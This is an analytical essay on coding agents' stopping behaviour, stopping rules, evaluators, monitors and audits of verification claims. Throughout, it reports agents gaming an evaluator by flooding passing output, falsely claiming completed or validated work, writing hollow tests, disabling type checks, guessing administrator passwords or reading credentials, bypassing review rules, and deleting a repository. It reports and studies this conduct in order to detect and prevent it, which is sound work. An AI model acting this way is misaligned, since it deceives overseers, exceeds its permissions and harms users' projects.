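The agents in *Done, But Still Working* (2026) behaved quite differently from Fu's. When one of an agent's own tests first passed, the experimenters asked whether it would submit now. The agents chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases. When they chose to continue, the patch already passed the hidden tests 61–72% of the time. These agents were fixing reported bugs, a much smaller job than the ones Fu describes, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general habit of quitting at the first passing test. It fits poor judgement of progress better, since these agents tended to err by doing too much.

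Poor judgement doesn't explain every early stop. In one *AgentSWE* run, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, and said every citation resolved, one round after the judge had told it that no citations matched. Claude Mythos Preview's review of Opus 4.8 also mentions interpretability evidence, from inspecting the model's internal activity, which suggests the model was aware it was taking a shortcut when it stopped early and presented the stop as a principled limitation.

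Context limits are a well-supported explanation for early stopping in one model but an unlikely one in another. In a post on harness design, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early when it estimated that it was near its context limit, and that Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing so. But Qwen3-Thinking ended its NL2Repo-Bench runs after 70 turns on average. At the benchmark's typical number of tokens per turn, the conversation and task document would total about 54,000 tokens by then, while most of the non-Claude models had context windows of about 256,000. A reasoning model may write more per turn, but it would have had to write several times as much to get near the limit.

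Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can extend the 80-file comparison suggested earlier, which has runs with and without a brevity instruction. In half the runs of each kind, the prompt also says that a reviewer will check every file against the log. If only the brevity instruction affects the agent's work, the problem is pressure from the user. If the promised review has a larger effect, the agent is probably adjusting its work to the check it expects, though neither result shows what happened in training.

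### Remedies and how they fail

#### A penalty for leaving early

A developer can penalize an agent for ending a run before a minimum number of tool calls, but this can teach the agent to make pointless calls. Suppose the minimum is 20 calls, the penalty is 0.2, and each call lowers the reward by 0.005. An agent that has finished the job after 12 calls loses 0.2 if it stops there, but only 0.04 if it first makes eight pointless calls, such as listing the same folder again. Training rewards this padding whenever the penalty is larger than the total deduction for the missing calls.

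Lowering the penalty may not help under GRPO, because when every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the penalty's size, as it does for a length penalty. Like the 100-turn cut-off, the minimum is also too high for small jobs and too low for large ones.

Applying the penalty only to failed runs at least avoids punishing quick successes. To detect padding, a developer can plot the number of calls in each run. A cluster of runs just above the minimum, with repeated calls near the end, means the agent is making extra calls to reach that minimum.

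#### A list of requirements

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* covers jobs that span many sessions. In its method, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, the first session turns the request into a list of features, each with test steps and marked as not yet passing. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had over 200 entries. A later session can then see what remains, instead of inferring from the existing code that the project is finished.

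A checklist is less reliable when the agent writes it or marks the items itself, because the agent can leave out a requirement or mark a feature as passing without testing it from end to end. In one session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to re-verify a job item by item. The agent replied that all 10 tasks were in place and the feature worked. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error, because the database lacked a column it needed.

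It is safer for the harness to run the test itself and then change the mark. For the 80 files, the harness can build the list from the folder and tick off a file only when the log shows that the agent opened it. The agent may still have opened a file without reading it carefully.

NL2Repo-Bench gives some idea of how much explicit requirements can help. When Ding and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 see all the scoring tests while it worked, its pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test from 3 to 18. Some of that gain will have come from details in the tests that the document left unclear, so this is an upper limit on what a list of requirements alone could achieve.

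#### A separate evaluator

Agents tend to praise their own work, so another option is to have a second agent decide when the job is done. In Anthropic's harness, the two agents agreed on the criteria for "done" before each stage, including 27 criteria for one stage. The second agent then clicked through the running application like a user, and the stage failed if any score fell below its threshold.

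The evaluator needed several rounds of correction before it was useful. At first, it found real problems, reasoned that they didn't matter, and approved the work. Anthropic compared the finished harness with a single agent on a request for a game-making program. The harness cost more than 20 times as much, but its game responded to input and the single agent's didn't. This was only one program, and the harness also had a planning agent, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator. With the later Opus 4.6, the evaluator still helped on tasks at the edge of the model's ability but was unnecessary on those the model handled reliably alone.

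An evaluator that relies on the agent's own record is open to manipulation. In one case Anthropic found during internal use of Opus 4.8, a second model read the last 400 kilobytes of the agent's record and sent the agent back to work if it saw failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the evaluator's script and decided that the evaluator was wrong. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to print enough passing output to push the old failures out of the part the evaluator read. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare. The defence is to have the evaluator run the tests and inspect the files itself.

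#### Forced continuation

The crudest remedy is a loop that sends the agent back to work whenever it tries to stop. Fu says this can help a lot but gives no figures. The loop works best when the harness can specify what is missing ("files 12 to 80 are unopened"), because a generic instruction to continue also makes agents that have already succeeded do unnecessary work.

A loop that ends only when a check passes is dangerous if the agent can't do the job. If the code it has to change doesn't exist, a false claim of completion may be the only way to pass. The harness should accept a report that names the obstacle and cites evidence from the run, and it should hand the job to a person after a fixed number of attempts. It should log both outcomes as given up, separately from completed jobs, so that failures don't look like successes.

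## Choosing a rule for when an agent may stop

A harness that sends an agent back to work when it stops too early also needs a rule for stopping an agent that carries on after it has finished or can no longer succeed. Such a rule is a form of efficiency pressure, but its harm is easier to measure than that of a length penalty. If the rule only ends the run, it doesn't change what the agent does before then, so a developer can take a finished run and check what the agent would have delivered if it had been stopped earlier.

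### How much work follows a correct patch

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after every step of an agent's run and later scored each version with the benchmark's hidden tests. They covered five models, two harnesses and three sets of software issues: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which spans nine programming languages. Their main experiments ran two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, on Verified and Multilingual. In the successful runs, a median of 35–60% of the steps came after the first correct patch. For two commercial models on Verified, the figure was 54% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 36% (GPT-6 Luna).

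In the settings where these later steps were categorized, 48–63% were verification and another 15–29% were reading and searching files. Agents seldom edited the source again, but those edits sometimes broke it. Of the runs that reached a correct patch, 1–8% ended without one.

The agent can't see the hidden tests, so these later steps look like waste only in hindsight, as does the text after a reasoning model's first correct answer. The last two columns of this table, calculated from Cim and colleagues' figures, compare a perfect stop with the simplest rule an agent could actually follow, submitting its first edit.

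| Model and test | Steps after first correct patch | Solved | Solved if stopped at first correct patch | Solved if stopped at first edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 35% | 43.8% | 44% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 37% | 22.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 60% | 56.0% | 59% | 41% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 54% | 48.0% | 52% | 25% |

Using the hidden tests to decide when to stop the agent would save a third to more than half of the steps in successful runs and solve a few more tasks. Always submitting the agent's first edit would lower the solve rate by 6 to 23 points. Because the hidden tests are incomplete, a late check that catches a bug they miss would be wrongly counted as waste.

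The figures understate the cost in one respect. The median conversation grew by 28–78% between the first correct patch and the end, so the late steps cost more than the early ones.

### Trying a rule on recorded runs

*Done, But Still Working* tests stopping rules that an agent could follow without seeing the hidden tests. The experimenters re-execute a recorded run's commands in a sandbox, without calling the model, and save the patch after each command. They score each patch with the hidden tests and add up the cost to that point. They can then compare the patch the agent would have submitted under a given rule with the one it submitted at the end of the run. The replayed final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, although this doesn't prove that every intermediate patch matched too.

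Most of the runs used the model Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the agent works through shell commands. After the repository's tests first passed, the agent ran about 18 more commands, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80–87% of them, it then submitted the patch it already had. The experimenters tried two main rules:

- First pass: submit as soon as a self-test passes.
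- Twice passed: submit when a self-test passes for the second time on the same patch.

Only the repository's own tests counted, and only after the agent had changed something. On 386 new runs covering 193 tasks, the twice-passed rule saved 23% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point. The first-pass rule saved 24–31%, depending on the set of runs, but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 points.

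The experimenters decided in advance to accept a rule only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than two points, and they recorded this in a dated internal log, not a public registry. The twice-passed rule failed that test, so the experiment did not establish that the rule preserved quality. It also did not show that the rule did serious harm. By the paper's calculation, detecting a one-point difference with this rule takes 221 tasks. Telling a one-point loss from a two-point loss takes about as many, and the replication had 193.

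An earlier analysis of the same runs passed the test because of a scoring mistake. The scoring left out changes the agent had staged in Git, so some finished patches looked empty and running to the end looked worse than it was. Correcting this moved the estimate from 0.0 to −1.0 points.

The twice-passed rule did better than several alternatives. Telling the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4%. Having a fresh copy of the model judge whether to stop, based on the issue, the patch and the passing test, saved 14.0%. On the same runs, the rule saved 20.8% with the same loss of success. The judge was too cautious and sent back 160 of 272 patches that were already correct. The experimenters also replayed runs with a cap on the number of turns, which ignores whether the patch works. They set the cap so that a quarter of unrestricted runs would exceed it. It saved 13–21%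 but lowered success by 8–16 points, or by up to 4.3 points if the agent could submit its current patch on reaching the cap. The comparisons with the judge and the cap used the older scoring.

#### Training the rule into the model

The experimenters also trained Qwen3.6-27B to apply the twice-passed rule by itself. They cut its own runs where the tests had passed twice, added a submission there for it to imitate, and mixed in examples of normal work from earlier in the runs. On 256 other tasks, the trained model cost 30% less and its success rate was 1.2 percentage points lower, averaged over six trainings with different random seeds. The change in success rate ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points, so this experiment also did not establish that quality was preserved.

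The results depended heavily on where the experimenters placed the stopping examples. When they placed them at random points, the model learned to give up and solved 2.2% of the tasks. When they placed them at realistic times but not after a passing test, the model's solve rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than the properly trained model's. Even the properly trained models submitted without any passing test more often than before. Training that rewards early finishes therefore risks teaching a model to stop without waiting for evidence that justifies stopping.

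### Where a stopping rule loses solutions

A stop lowers the success rate only if the agent would have gone on to repair its patch. *Done, But Still Working* turns this into an exact formula:

change in success = −(share of runs stopped) × (share of those whose patch would have changed) × (net repair per change)

Net repair per change is the share of changed patches that go from wrong to right, minus the share that go from right to wrong.

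Suppose a rule stops 70% of runs, 40% of the stopped runs would have changed their patch if allowed to continue, and the net repair is 0.1. The loss is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. If only 10% of the stopped runs would have changed their patch, the loss is 0.7 points at the same net repair.

The real figures for the twice-passed rule show much the same contrast. SWE-agent is a fuller harness, with its own file editor and a review step before submission. Qwen3.6-27B ran in both harnesses.

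| Harness | Runs stopped | Patch would have changed | Net repair per change | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 88% | 40% | 0.08 | −2.8 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | about 40% (implied by the other figures) | 10% | 0.07 | −0.3 points |

The paper attributes the larger loss in SWE-agent to the agent making later changes four times as often there as in mini-SWE-agent. These changes were about equally useful in both harnesses. The rule also stopped about twice as many runs in SWE-agent, which accounts for part of the difference, but it saved 54% of the cost. The −1.0 from the replication is a fairer estimate than the −0.3 for mini-SWE-agent, which is probably too favourable because it includes the runs the experimenters used to design their rules.

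The formula also explains why a stopping rule based on unreliable tests can do little harm. When a self-test passed in mini-SWE-agent, the patch still failed the hidden tests in 25–34% of cases, but the agent later corrected it in only 2–6% of cases. Stopping the other runs with faulty patches saved money, since they would have failed anyway.

Net repair can be negative. After its tests had passed twice, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired (−0.18 per change), so stopping it there raised success by 0.9 points. A strong model may also gain little from reviewing its finished work. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed its finished patches for 470 tasks at a very high effort level, without running tests. The review repaired seven patches and broke two, raising the number of tasks solved from 380 to 385.

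Some agents hardly ever trigger this kind of rule. Qwen3-Coder, two Gemma 4 models and GLM-4.7-Flash had the repository's tests pass in at most 6% of their runs, in some cases because they checked their work with their own scripts. A looser rule counted any script that ran without an error as a passed check. Stopping Qwen3.6-27B at the first such check lowered its success rate by 8.7 points, so a script that runs cleanly is much weaker evidence than a passing test suite.

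The formula also helps in judging other methods. *EET* (2026) uses experience from earlier runs to decide when to stop, and reports savings of 19–55% with at most a 0.2% loss in the share of issues solved. It stopped early on an average of 11.3% of issues. To lower success by two percentage points, about 18% of those stops would have had to prevent a repair, which seems unlikely. For some agents, though, much of the saving came from skipping repeated rounds of generating and selecting patches, which a developer would have to assess separately.

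### Runs that will never succeed

Rules based on passing tests don't help with runs that are going to fail. With perfect hindsight, stopping Qwen3.6-27B at the best moment in mini-SWE-agent would have saved 75% of the cost, and 36 of those 75 percentage points would have come from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded. If the agent could stop only when its own tests passed or at the normal end of the run, even perfect choices would have saved only 25%.

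One option is therefore to predict failure and stop early, as *StopLoss* (2026) does. It warns that this can lower an agent's success rate unnoticed, so it reports the runs it stopped wrongly alongside the savings. According to *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a monitor can predict failure accurately and still lead to bad decisions about restarting, because abandoning a run gives up its remaining chance of success and leaves the new attempt with only the rest of the budget. For example, if a monitor flags runs that still have a 20% chance of success, its predictions of failure are right 80% of the time. In *Done, But Still Working*, a second run succeeded 16% of the time after a first had failed. At that rate, restarting the flagged runs lowers the success rate and uses more of the budget.

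#### When only outside help can fix the problem

The case for stopping is clearer when the agent is blocked by something it has no permission or means to fix. *Knowing When to Stop* created such cases by adding faults to the environments of 102 software repair tasks. One fault was a source folder that the agent could read but not change. For each fault, the paper defined what the agent had to observe before it could know that it needed help. For the read-only folder, that was a refused edit plus either a sign that the administrator account owned the folder or a refused attempt to change its permissions.

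Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps. When only outside help could fix the fault, the agents collected the necessary evidence in 98.6% of runs, on average by about the eighth step. Even so, 33.5% of runs used all 80 steps, although the agents could have ended the run honestly by marking the work as unverified.

Models varied widely around this average. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in 90% of these runs and Kimi K2.5 in 87%, while the two GPT-5.6 models never did. Persistence also led to worse behavior than wasting steps. In 3.8% of the runs, the agent tried actions such as guessing an administrator password or reading protected credentials.

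The researchers first gave the agents a tool for handing the job to a person, with instructions on when to use it. In pairs of runs where the agent collected the evidence both with and without the tool, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it. The average number of tool calls made after the agent had the evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 19.7% of its blocked runs.

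The tool also caused some premature handoffs. In one test, the sandbox failed twice and then recovered. In ten of the 816 runs with the tool, the agent handed the job over anyway and delivered an empty patch. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra. In all ten, the agent first hit the fault while using its file editor. In fourteen other runs, the same two models hit the fault in the same way but carried on. All fourteen produced a patch, and eight passed the hidden tests. A handoff tool should therefore come with an instruction to retry first, or with a harness that retries automatically.

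The other aid was a monitor in the harness, which the researchers tested on Qwen3-Coder 30B. When the monitor detected that the administrator owned a file and that the agent had been refused both an edit and a permission change on it, it listed all three facts in a reminder and offered a partly completed request for help. The agent still decided what to do. After a handoff, a script repaired the environment and the agent resumed with its remaining steps. Handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs, and the share of tasks eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

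The monitor sent no reminders on healthy tasks or during temporary faults, so it can't have caused premature handoffs there. This was partly because it ignored connection failures, since repeated failures alone don't show whether an outage will last. It therefore didn't help when the sandbox was permanently lost.

On 149 healthy tasks, the success rate was 50.3% without the monitor's reminders and 49.0% with them enabled. The researchers wanted to rule out a loss of more than three percentage points and could not. But the monitor never intervened in those runs, so the difference must be due to chance. Under the formula for stopping rules, a better measure is how often the monitor intervenes on healthy tasks. It intervened in none of the 149 runs, so the true rate is probably below about 2%, and the loss on similar tasks can't be larger than that rate.

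### A procedure for a new agent

A developer can learn a lot about a stopping rule before scoring any patches. This procedure follows the method of *Done, But Still Working*, with some additions.

1. Set the largest acceptable loss. Then record normal runs, saving every command, output and token count, and the complete patch after each step. The patch must include staged changes and new files.
2. Apply several rules to the records, such as stopping after one, two, three or four passes on the same patch. For each one, calculate the saving, the share of runs it stops and the share of those whose patch later changes. None of this needs hidden tests.
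3. Multiply the two shares. Net repair can't exceed 1, so the product is the largest loss the rule could have caused in these runs. If a rule stops 30% of runs and 5% of those would have changed, the loss can't exceed 1.5 points. For Qwen3.6-27B, the ceiling is about 4 points in mini-SWE-agent but 35 in SWE-agent.
4. If the ceiling is too high, use hidden tests to measure net repair. Only the runs whose patch changed need scoring, at the stop and at the end. With SWE-agent's figures, that is about 70 patches for every 100 runs.
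5. Choose a rule, and confirm it on tasks that played no part in the choice.

Using another agent's net repair would avoid step 4, but it isn't safe. The experimenters predicted each agent's loss from the others' average, and the prediction failed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose later changes did more harm than good.

This table shows how many tasks each comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change in success, with two runs per task. The SWE-agent figure is calculated from the paper's standard error.

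| Comparison | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Twice-passed rule and full run, same recorded runs, mini-SWE-agent | 56 |
| First-pass rule and full run, same recorded runs, mini-SWE-agent | 139 |
| Twice-passed rule and full run, same recorded runs, SWE-agent | about 620 |
| Fine-tuned and original agent, separate new runs | 1,184 |

Using the same runs helps because most runs end the same way with or without the rule, so luck affects both results equally. The advantage shrinks when the rule changes many outcomes, as it does in SWE-agent. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so using it for the last comparison would require more runs per task; 296 tasks are enough with eight runs each.

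To choose between rules that all stay within the acceptable loss, the developer can compare the extra cost of waiting with the extra tasks solved:

break-even value of a solved task = extra cost per run ÷ extra success per run

In SWE-agent, each further pass up to the fourth raised success by 0.6–2.6 points. The break-even value of an additional solved task was between 0.8 and 8.4 million fresh input tokens, or roughly $1 to $10 at the GPT-5 input price quoted earlier. I'd wait for the fourth pass in that harness, since a missed fix usually costs a developer more than $10 in time. Stopping there still saved 32–35% and lowered success by at most 0.6 points. In mini-SWE-agent, waiting was seldom worthwhile. On 178 of the tasks, each further pass changed success by at most 0.1 points. On another 115, however, stopping at the first pass lowered success by 3.0 points, so the choice needs to be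 confirmed on fresh tasks.

Recorded runs can't be used to test anything that changes what the agent does before it stops, such as a new prompt, a handoff tool or further training. Those changes need new runs, as do combinations of a stopping rule with other ways of saving money. Combining the twice-passed rule with a method that removes old tool results from the conversation saved only 3.5% in total where cached tokens were cheap, compared with 21.8% for the rule alone. Removing old results forces the model to process much of the conversation again at full price, and the shortened runs ended before the later savings could make up for that.

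## Checking whether verification was skipped

A stopping rule based on passing tests works only if the agent ran the tests and the tests could have failed. Someone has to compare the agent's report with the log of commands and outputs, because a claim that "all tests pass" may be out of date or invented.

### Four ways to skip a check

The examples in this table come from the shop task in the first section, where a function returns the discount instead of the discounted price.

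| What went wrong | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No check | The agent edits the function and the checkout, then stops. | No command after the last edit runs the code. |
| Hollow check | The agent tests that 50% off 100 gives 50. | The test also passes on the broken code, because the discount and the discounted price are both 50. |
| Unreported failure | The checkout test fails, and the report mentions only the function. | The log contains a failure that the agent neither fixed nor disclosed. |
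| Invented check | The report says that the checkout test passed. | No command in the log ran that test. |

Skipping a check can be harmless if the agent doesn't claim to have run it. An agent that hides a failure or reports a check it didn't run misleads the user, even when the code works.

### Checks that cannot fail

Hollow checks are the hardest to notice, because the log contains a real test that passed. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind training task that produces them. Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes test cases for a programming problem and gets a reward if they are valid and correct. It then writes the code, and part of its reward depends on whether the code passes those tests. The reward doesn't measure how much of the problem the tests cover.

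Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. For example, if every test for a prime-number checker uses a prime, code that always answers "yes" will pass. Across ten training runs, the reward was high but the score on better, hidden tests was low.

Farquhar and colleagues prevented this by rewarding each step separately. An overseer estimated how useful the tests would be for the rest of the task, and the model's reward for writing them didn't include credit for easily passing them later. The resulting model scored lower on the training reward but did much better on the hidden tests.

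They designed this task to bring out the problem, so it doesn't show how often hollow tests occur in practice. But it shows that hollow tests can arise without efficiency pressure, since no part of the reward they describe depends on length. A length penalty would probably also encourage hollow tests, because trivial tests and trivial code are short, but the experiment doesn't test that.

A developer can catch many useless tests by running the agent's new tests on the code from before the agent's changes. If the tests are supposed to cover a bug, at least one should fail. A new feature has no earlier version to test, but the developer can break the finished code on purpose, for instance by making a function always return the same value, and see whether any test fails.

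An agent can also make an existing check ineffective. In one real coding session, an agent got type errors in its test files and wrote a loop that added a line to each file to turn off type checking. Changing a test can be legitimate, because some tests contain mistakes, but the changed test must still be able to catch the errors it was meant to catch.

### Comparing the report with the log

An audit needs the agent's messages, the full log and the final files.

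1. Collect every statement the agent made about what it did or what works. Include commit messages and ticked checklists, but leave out plans and clearly marked guesses.
2. For each statement, find the command that could support it. If the agent says a test passed and no command ran that test, the agent invented the check.
3. Look at what happened after the command. If the agent then edited the code, the check covered an older version.
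4. Read the output as well as the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. Sending test output through a second program can replace a failure code with a success code, and some test runners report success when they find no tests to run.
5. Compare the scope of the check with the scope of the claim. A page request that ends at a login screen doesn't show that the page behind it works.
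6. Go through the log again for failures. For each one, look for a later pass of the same check or a mention in the report.
7. Try new and changed tests on broken code, as described above.

A caveat counts only if it names the gap. "Let me know if you hit any issues" doesn't tell the user that the agent never ran the tests. Here is an invented audit of the shop task:

| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Result |
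|---|---|---|
| "Fixed the discount function" | An edit that corrects the function | Supported |
| "All 40 tests pass" | A run with 40 passes, followed by an edit to the checkout | No check of the final version |
| "Added a test for the bug" | A new test that also passes on the old code | Hollow check |
| "Confirmed that the checkout charges 80" | No command that runs the checkout | Invented check |
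| (nothing) | A failed type check that the agent never repeated | Unreported failure |

A program can do much of this by listing test commands, exit codes and edits in order. But agents often check their work with their own scripts, and a program that recognises only standard test commands will wrongly mark those runs as unchecked.

#### How often it happens in real use

Researchers applied a similar audit to 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from a public dataset and some from their own work. They counted a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or better verified than the record supported. They also looked for sessions where the agent weakened or bypassed a test or review without permission. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric. For each severe finding, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case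 that nothing was wrong, then decided whether to uphold the finding.

Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions and severe bypassing of checks in 1.9%. A case was severe if the conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live.

The rate of skipped checks could be much higher, because the figures leave out milder cases and the researchers chose not to measure laziness, since it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something. The rate of bypassing also depends on how many rules there are to break. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules.

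Agents that skipped checks often described the decision as pragmatic or expedient. One was told to follow a full review process but decided a small fix didn't need it and built the fix directly. This looks like saving effort, but transcripts alone can't show whether efficiency pressure caused the habit.

### How much checking is redundant

The case for cutting checks is that most don't change the answer. For *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues collected 3,427 answers from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, then used a language model to mark every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. In over 90% of cases, the reasoning that followed led back to the same answer. For most models, it corrected a wrong answer less than 2% of the time. The text after the first answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the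 model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Some of those rechecks confirmed a wrong answer. A model that rechecks its own reasoning can easily repeat its mistake, so its confirmation is weaker evidence than a test that runs the code.

Kang and colleagues then used a small model to detect the first answer in Qwen3-8B's trace and end the reasoning there. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. When a second small model identified problems likely to need more reflection and let Qwen3-8B continue to a third answer on those, the token reduction was 24.5% and accuracy was 81.8%. The 3.8-point drop from stopping at the first answer was larger than the gain from later reflection in any of the eight models, so the detector probably sometimes stopped Qwen3-8B before it had actually reached an answer.

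Their training experiment suggests that deleting redundant checks from training data can make models less accurate. They fine-tuned two models on correct traces cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on traces with six answers led to scores about four points higher than training on traces with one, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The models seem to have learned something from the extra reflection even though it hadn't changed the answer in the traces. This was training by imitation, so a length penalty in reinforcement learning could have a different effect.

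#### Suppressing only the useless rechecks

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied rechecks of intermediate results, such as redoing a sum halfway through a solution. They used GPT-5 to label the steps in the traces and found that 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

Their method is meant to skip the unnecessary rechecks and keep the rest. A small classifier detects when the model is about to recheck something. A search program then finds the 30 most similar rechecks in a store of 10,000 from earlier problems. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, the program inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking. For comparison, they also suppressed every recheck the classifier detected.

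| Model | Every recheck suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.2 points, 11.4% fewer tokens | +0.9 points, 8.6% fewer tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | −2.3 points, 11.0% fewer tokens | −0.8 points, 7.8% fewer tokens |
| QwQ-32B | −2.1 points, 12.7% fewer tokens | +0.1 points, 8.9% fewer tokens |

The accuracy changes here are plain averages over the five test sets. The averages printed in the paper don't match its individual results and make selective suppression look better for QwQ-32B (+0.57). The saving of "up to 20.3%" in the abstract comes from suppressing every recheck, while the selective method saved at most 16.8%.

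Selective suppression looks better than suppressing everything, since it kept about three-quarters of the saving and lost less accuracy in all three models. But individual results ranged from −2.9 to +4.2 points, and some of the test sets have only 30 or 40 problems, so these experiments can't rule out a small loss. The method also depends on having similar past rechecks in its store. About 30% of the stored rechecks had been necessary, far more than the 5–15% in the analysed traces, so the share of wasted rechecks varies a good deal with the problems and the counting method.

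### When a rare correction is worth paying for

A low correction rate doesn't make a check worthless. Its value also depends on what an error costs:

net value = (share of results corrected − share broken) × cost of an error − cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $0.10, corrects 2% of results and breaks none. It pays for itself if an error costs more than $5.

| Invented error | Cost of the error | Expected saving | Net value of the check |
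|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong label on an internal page | $1 | $0.02 | −$0.08 |
| A broken build that a developer has to repair | $40 | $0.80 | +$0.70 |
| A checkout that undercharges customers for a day | $2,000 | $40 | +$39.90 |

In every row, 98% of the checks change nothing. Even if checks on the checkout corrected only one result in 1,000, each would save $2 on average, or 20 times its cost.

The maths experiments measure how often a recheck helps, but they count every wrong answer as equally bad. A fixed length penalty in training does the same, since it sets the same trade-off between saving tokens and avoiding errors whether the error is a wrong label or a wrong charge. A developer who wants the agent to check payments more carefully than labels has to build that difference into the reward or have the harness require a check on payments.

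The formula also leaves out checks that find an error the agent can't fix. If the agent reports the failure, the user knows not to release the code.

### Whether length rewards remove checks

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* reports the most direct measurements. Its training method gives a bonus to correct answers that stay within a target length. GPT-4.1 mini labelled the behaviours in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces on AIME 2024 during training. Backtracking fell from over 30% of labelled behaviours to just above 10%, while verification's share stayed stable. The researchers conclude that training preserved the core reasoning behaviours and removed unnecessary backtracking.

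However, a stable share of a much shorter trace can mean far fewer checks. At the setting they analysed, the average AIME trace shrank from 15,956 tokens to 5,263. If the original trace had 100 labelled behaviours, 20 of them checks, a shorter trace with the same number of behaviours per token would have about 33. At the same 20% share, only about seven of those would be checks. To keep all 20 checks at that share, the model would have to fit three times as many behaviours into each thousand tokens.

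The shares also suggest that training removed checks. If it had removed only backtracks, the share of checks in this example would have risen from 20% to about 26%. It stayed at 20%, so either the number of checks fell too or other behaviours became more frequent. The second explanation seems unlikely because the trace became two-thirds shorter.

In *Apriel-Reasoner*, by contrast, the number of steps stayed about the same while the share of them devoted to verification rose, so the model did check more often.

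If the model skipped more checks after training, its accuracy did not visibly suffer. Its AIME score rose from 28.9% to 31.5%, and its MATH500 score stayed at 83.9%. But training may have improved the model's first attempts enough to hide any harm from skipped checks.

These results also come from maths traces, where a check is just more text. The evidence is less direct for agents that run tests. Weinberger and Hozez changed the prompt rather than the training, and CARE-PO penalized every kind of tool call, so neither experiment shows how a length reward affects test runs. To find out, a developer could train an agent with and without the reward, then compare how many tests each version runs per task and how often it runs a check after its last edit.

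### Adding checks in the harness

A harness can prompt the model to check its work or supply the checks itself. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared 17 ways of doing this with seven coding models. They used about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and ran each task three times.

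Without added verification, the agents seldom tested an edit straight away. On Terminal-Bench, only 6.2–13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited a file were followed by a recognised check before the next editing turn or the end of the run. The experimenters applied no special efficiency pressure, although the models' training may have included some. The figure also makes the agents look more careless than they were, because an agent that makes ten edits and then tests the finished program scores only 10%, though that one test may be enough.

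The designs fall into four groups. The harness can tell the agent at the start to verify its work, remind it during the work, or send it back to check when it tries to finish. It can also give the work to a separate reviewer. This table lists the average change across the seven models for each design in a group. For the third group, it covers only the three designs in which the harness rejects the agent's first attempt to finish. Each cost is a multiple of the cost without the addition.

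| Addition | Terminal-Bench (55.1% without it) | SWE-bench Verified (70.9% without it) | Cost on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 points | 1.03–1.08×, 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 points | −0.3 to +3.6 points | 0.90–1.12×, 0.85–0.89× |
| Rejecting the first attempt to finish | +2.1 to +6.0 points | +4.1 to +6.2 points | 1.60–1.76×, 1.48–1.56× |
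| Separate reviewer | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points | 1.13–1.25×, 1.00–1.04× |

With this number of runs, chance could easily move an average by two or three points, so the differences between instructions and reminders are too small to rely on. Results for single models are even less reliable. The reviewer's advantage is more convincing because all four versions raised average accuracy on both benchmarks, at a modest cost.

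When reminded to check their work, the agents wrote 14–25% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench and 7–10% fewer on SWE-bench Verified. This may be because testing early keeps an agent from building on a mistake, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

#### What each remedy fixes

Reminders mainly address missing checks. When a reminder followed an edit, the agent ran a recognised check within two turns 58–72% of the time. But the agent still chose what to check. In one task, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a rewritten database query gave the right output but missed the requirement that it run fast enough.

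Extra checking can also do damage. When told to verify its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, which also destroyed the deployment setup. It failed a task it had passed without the instruction. Checks that change files are safer to run in a copy of the project.

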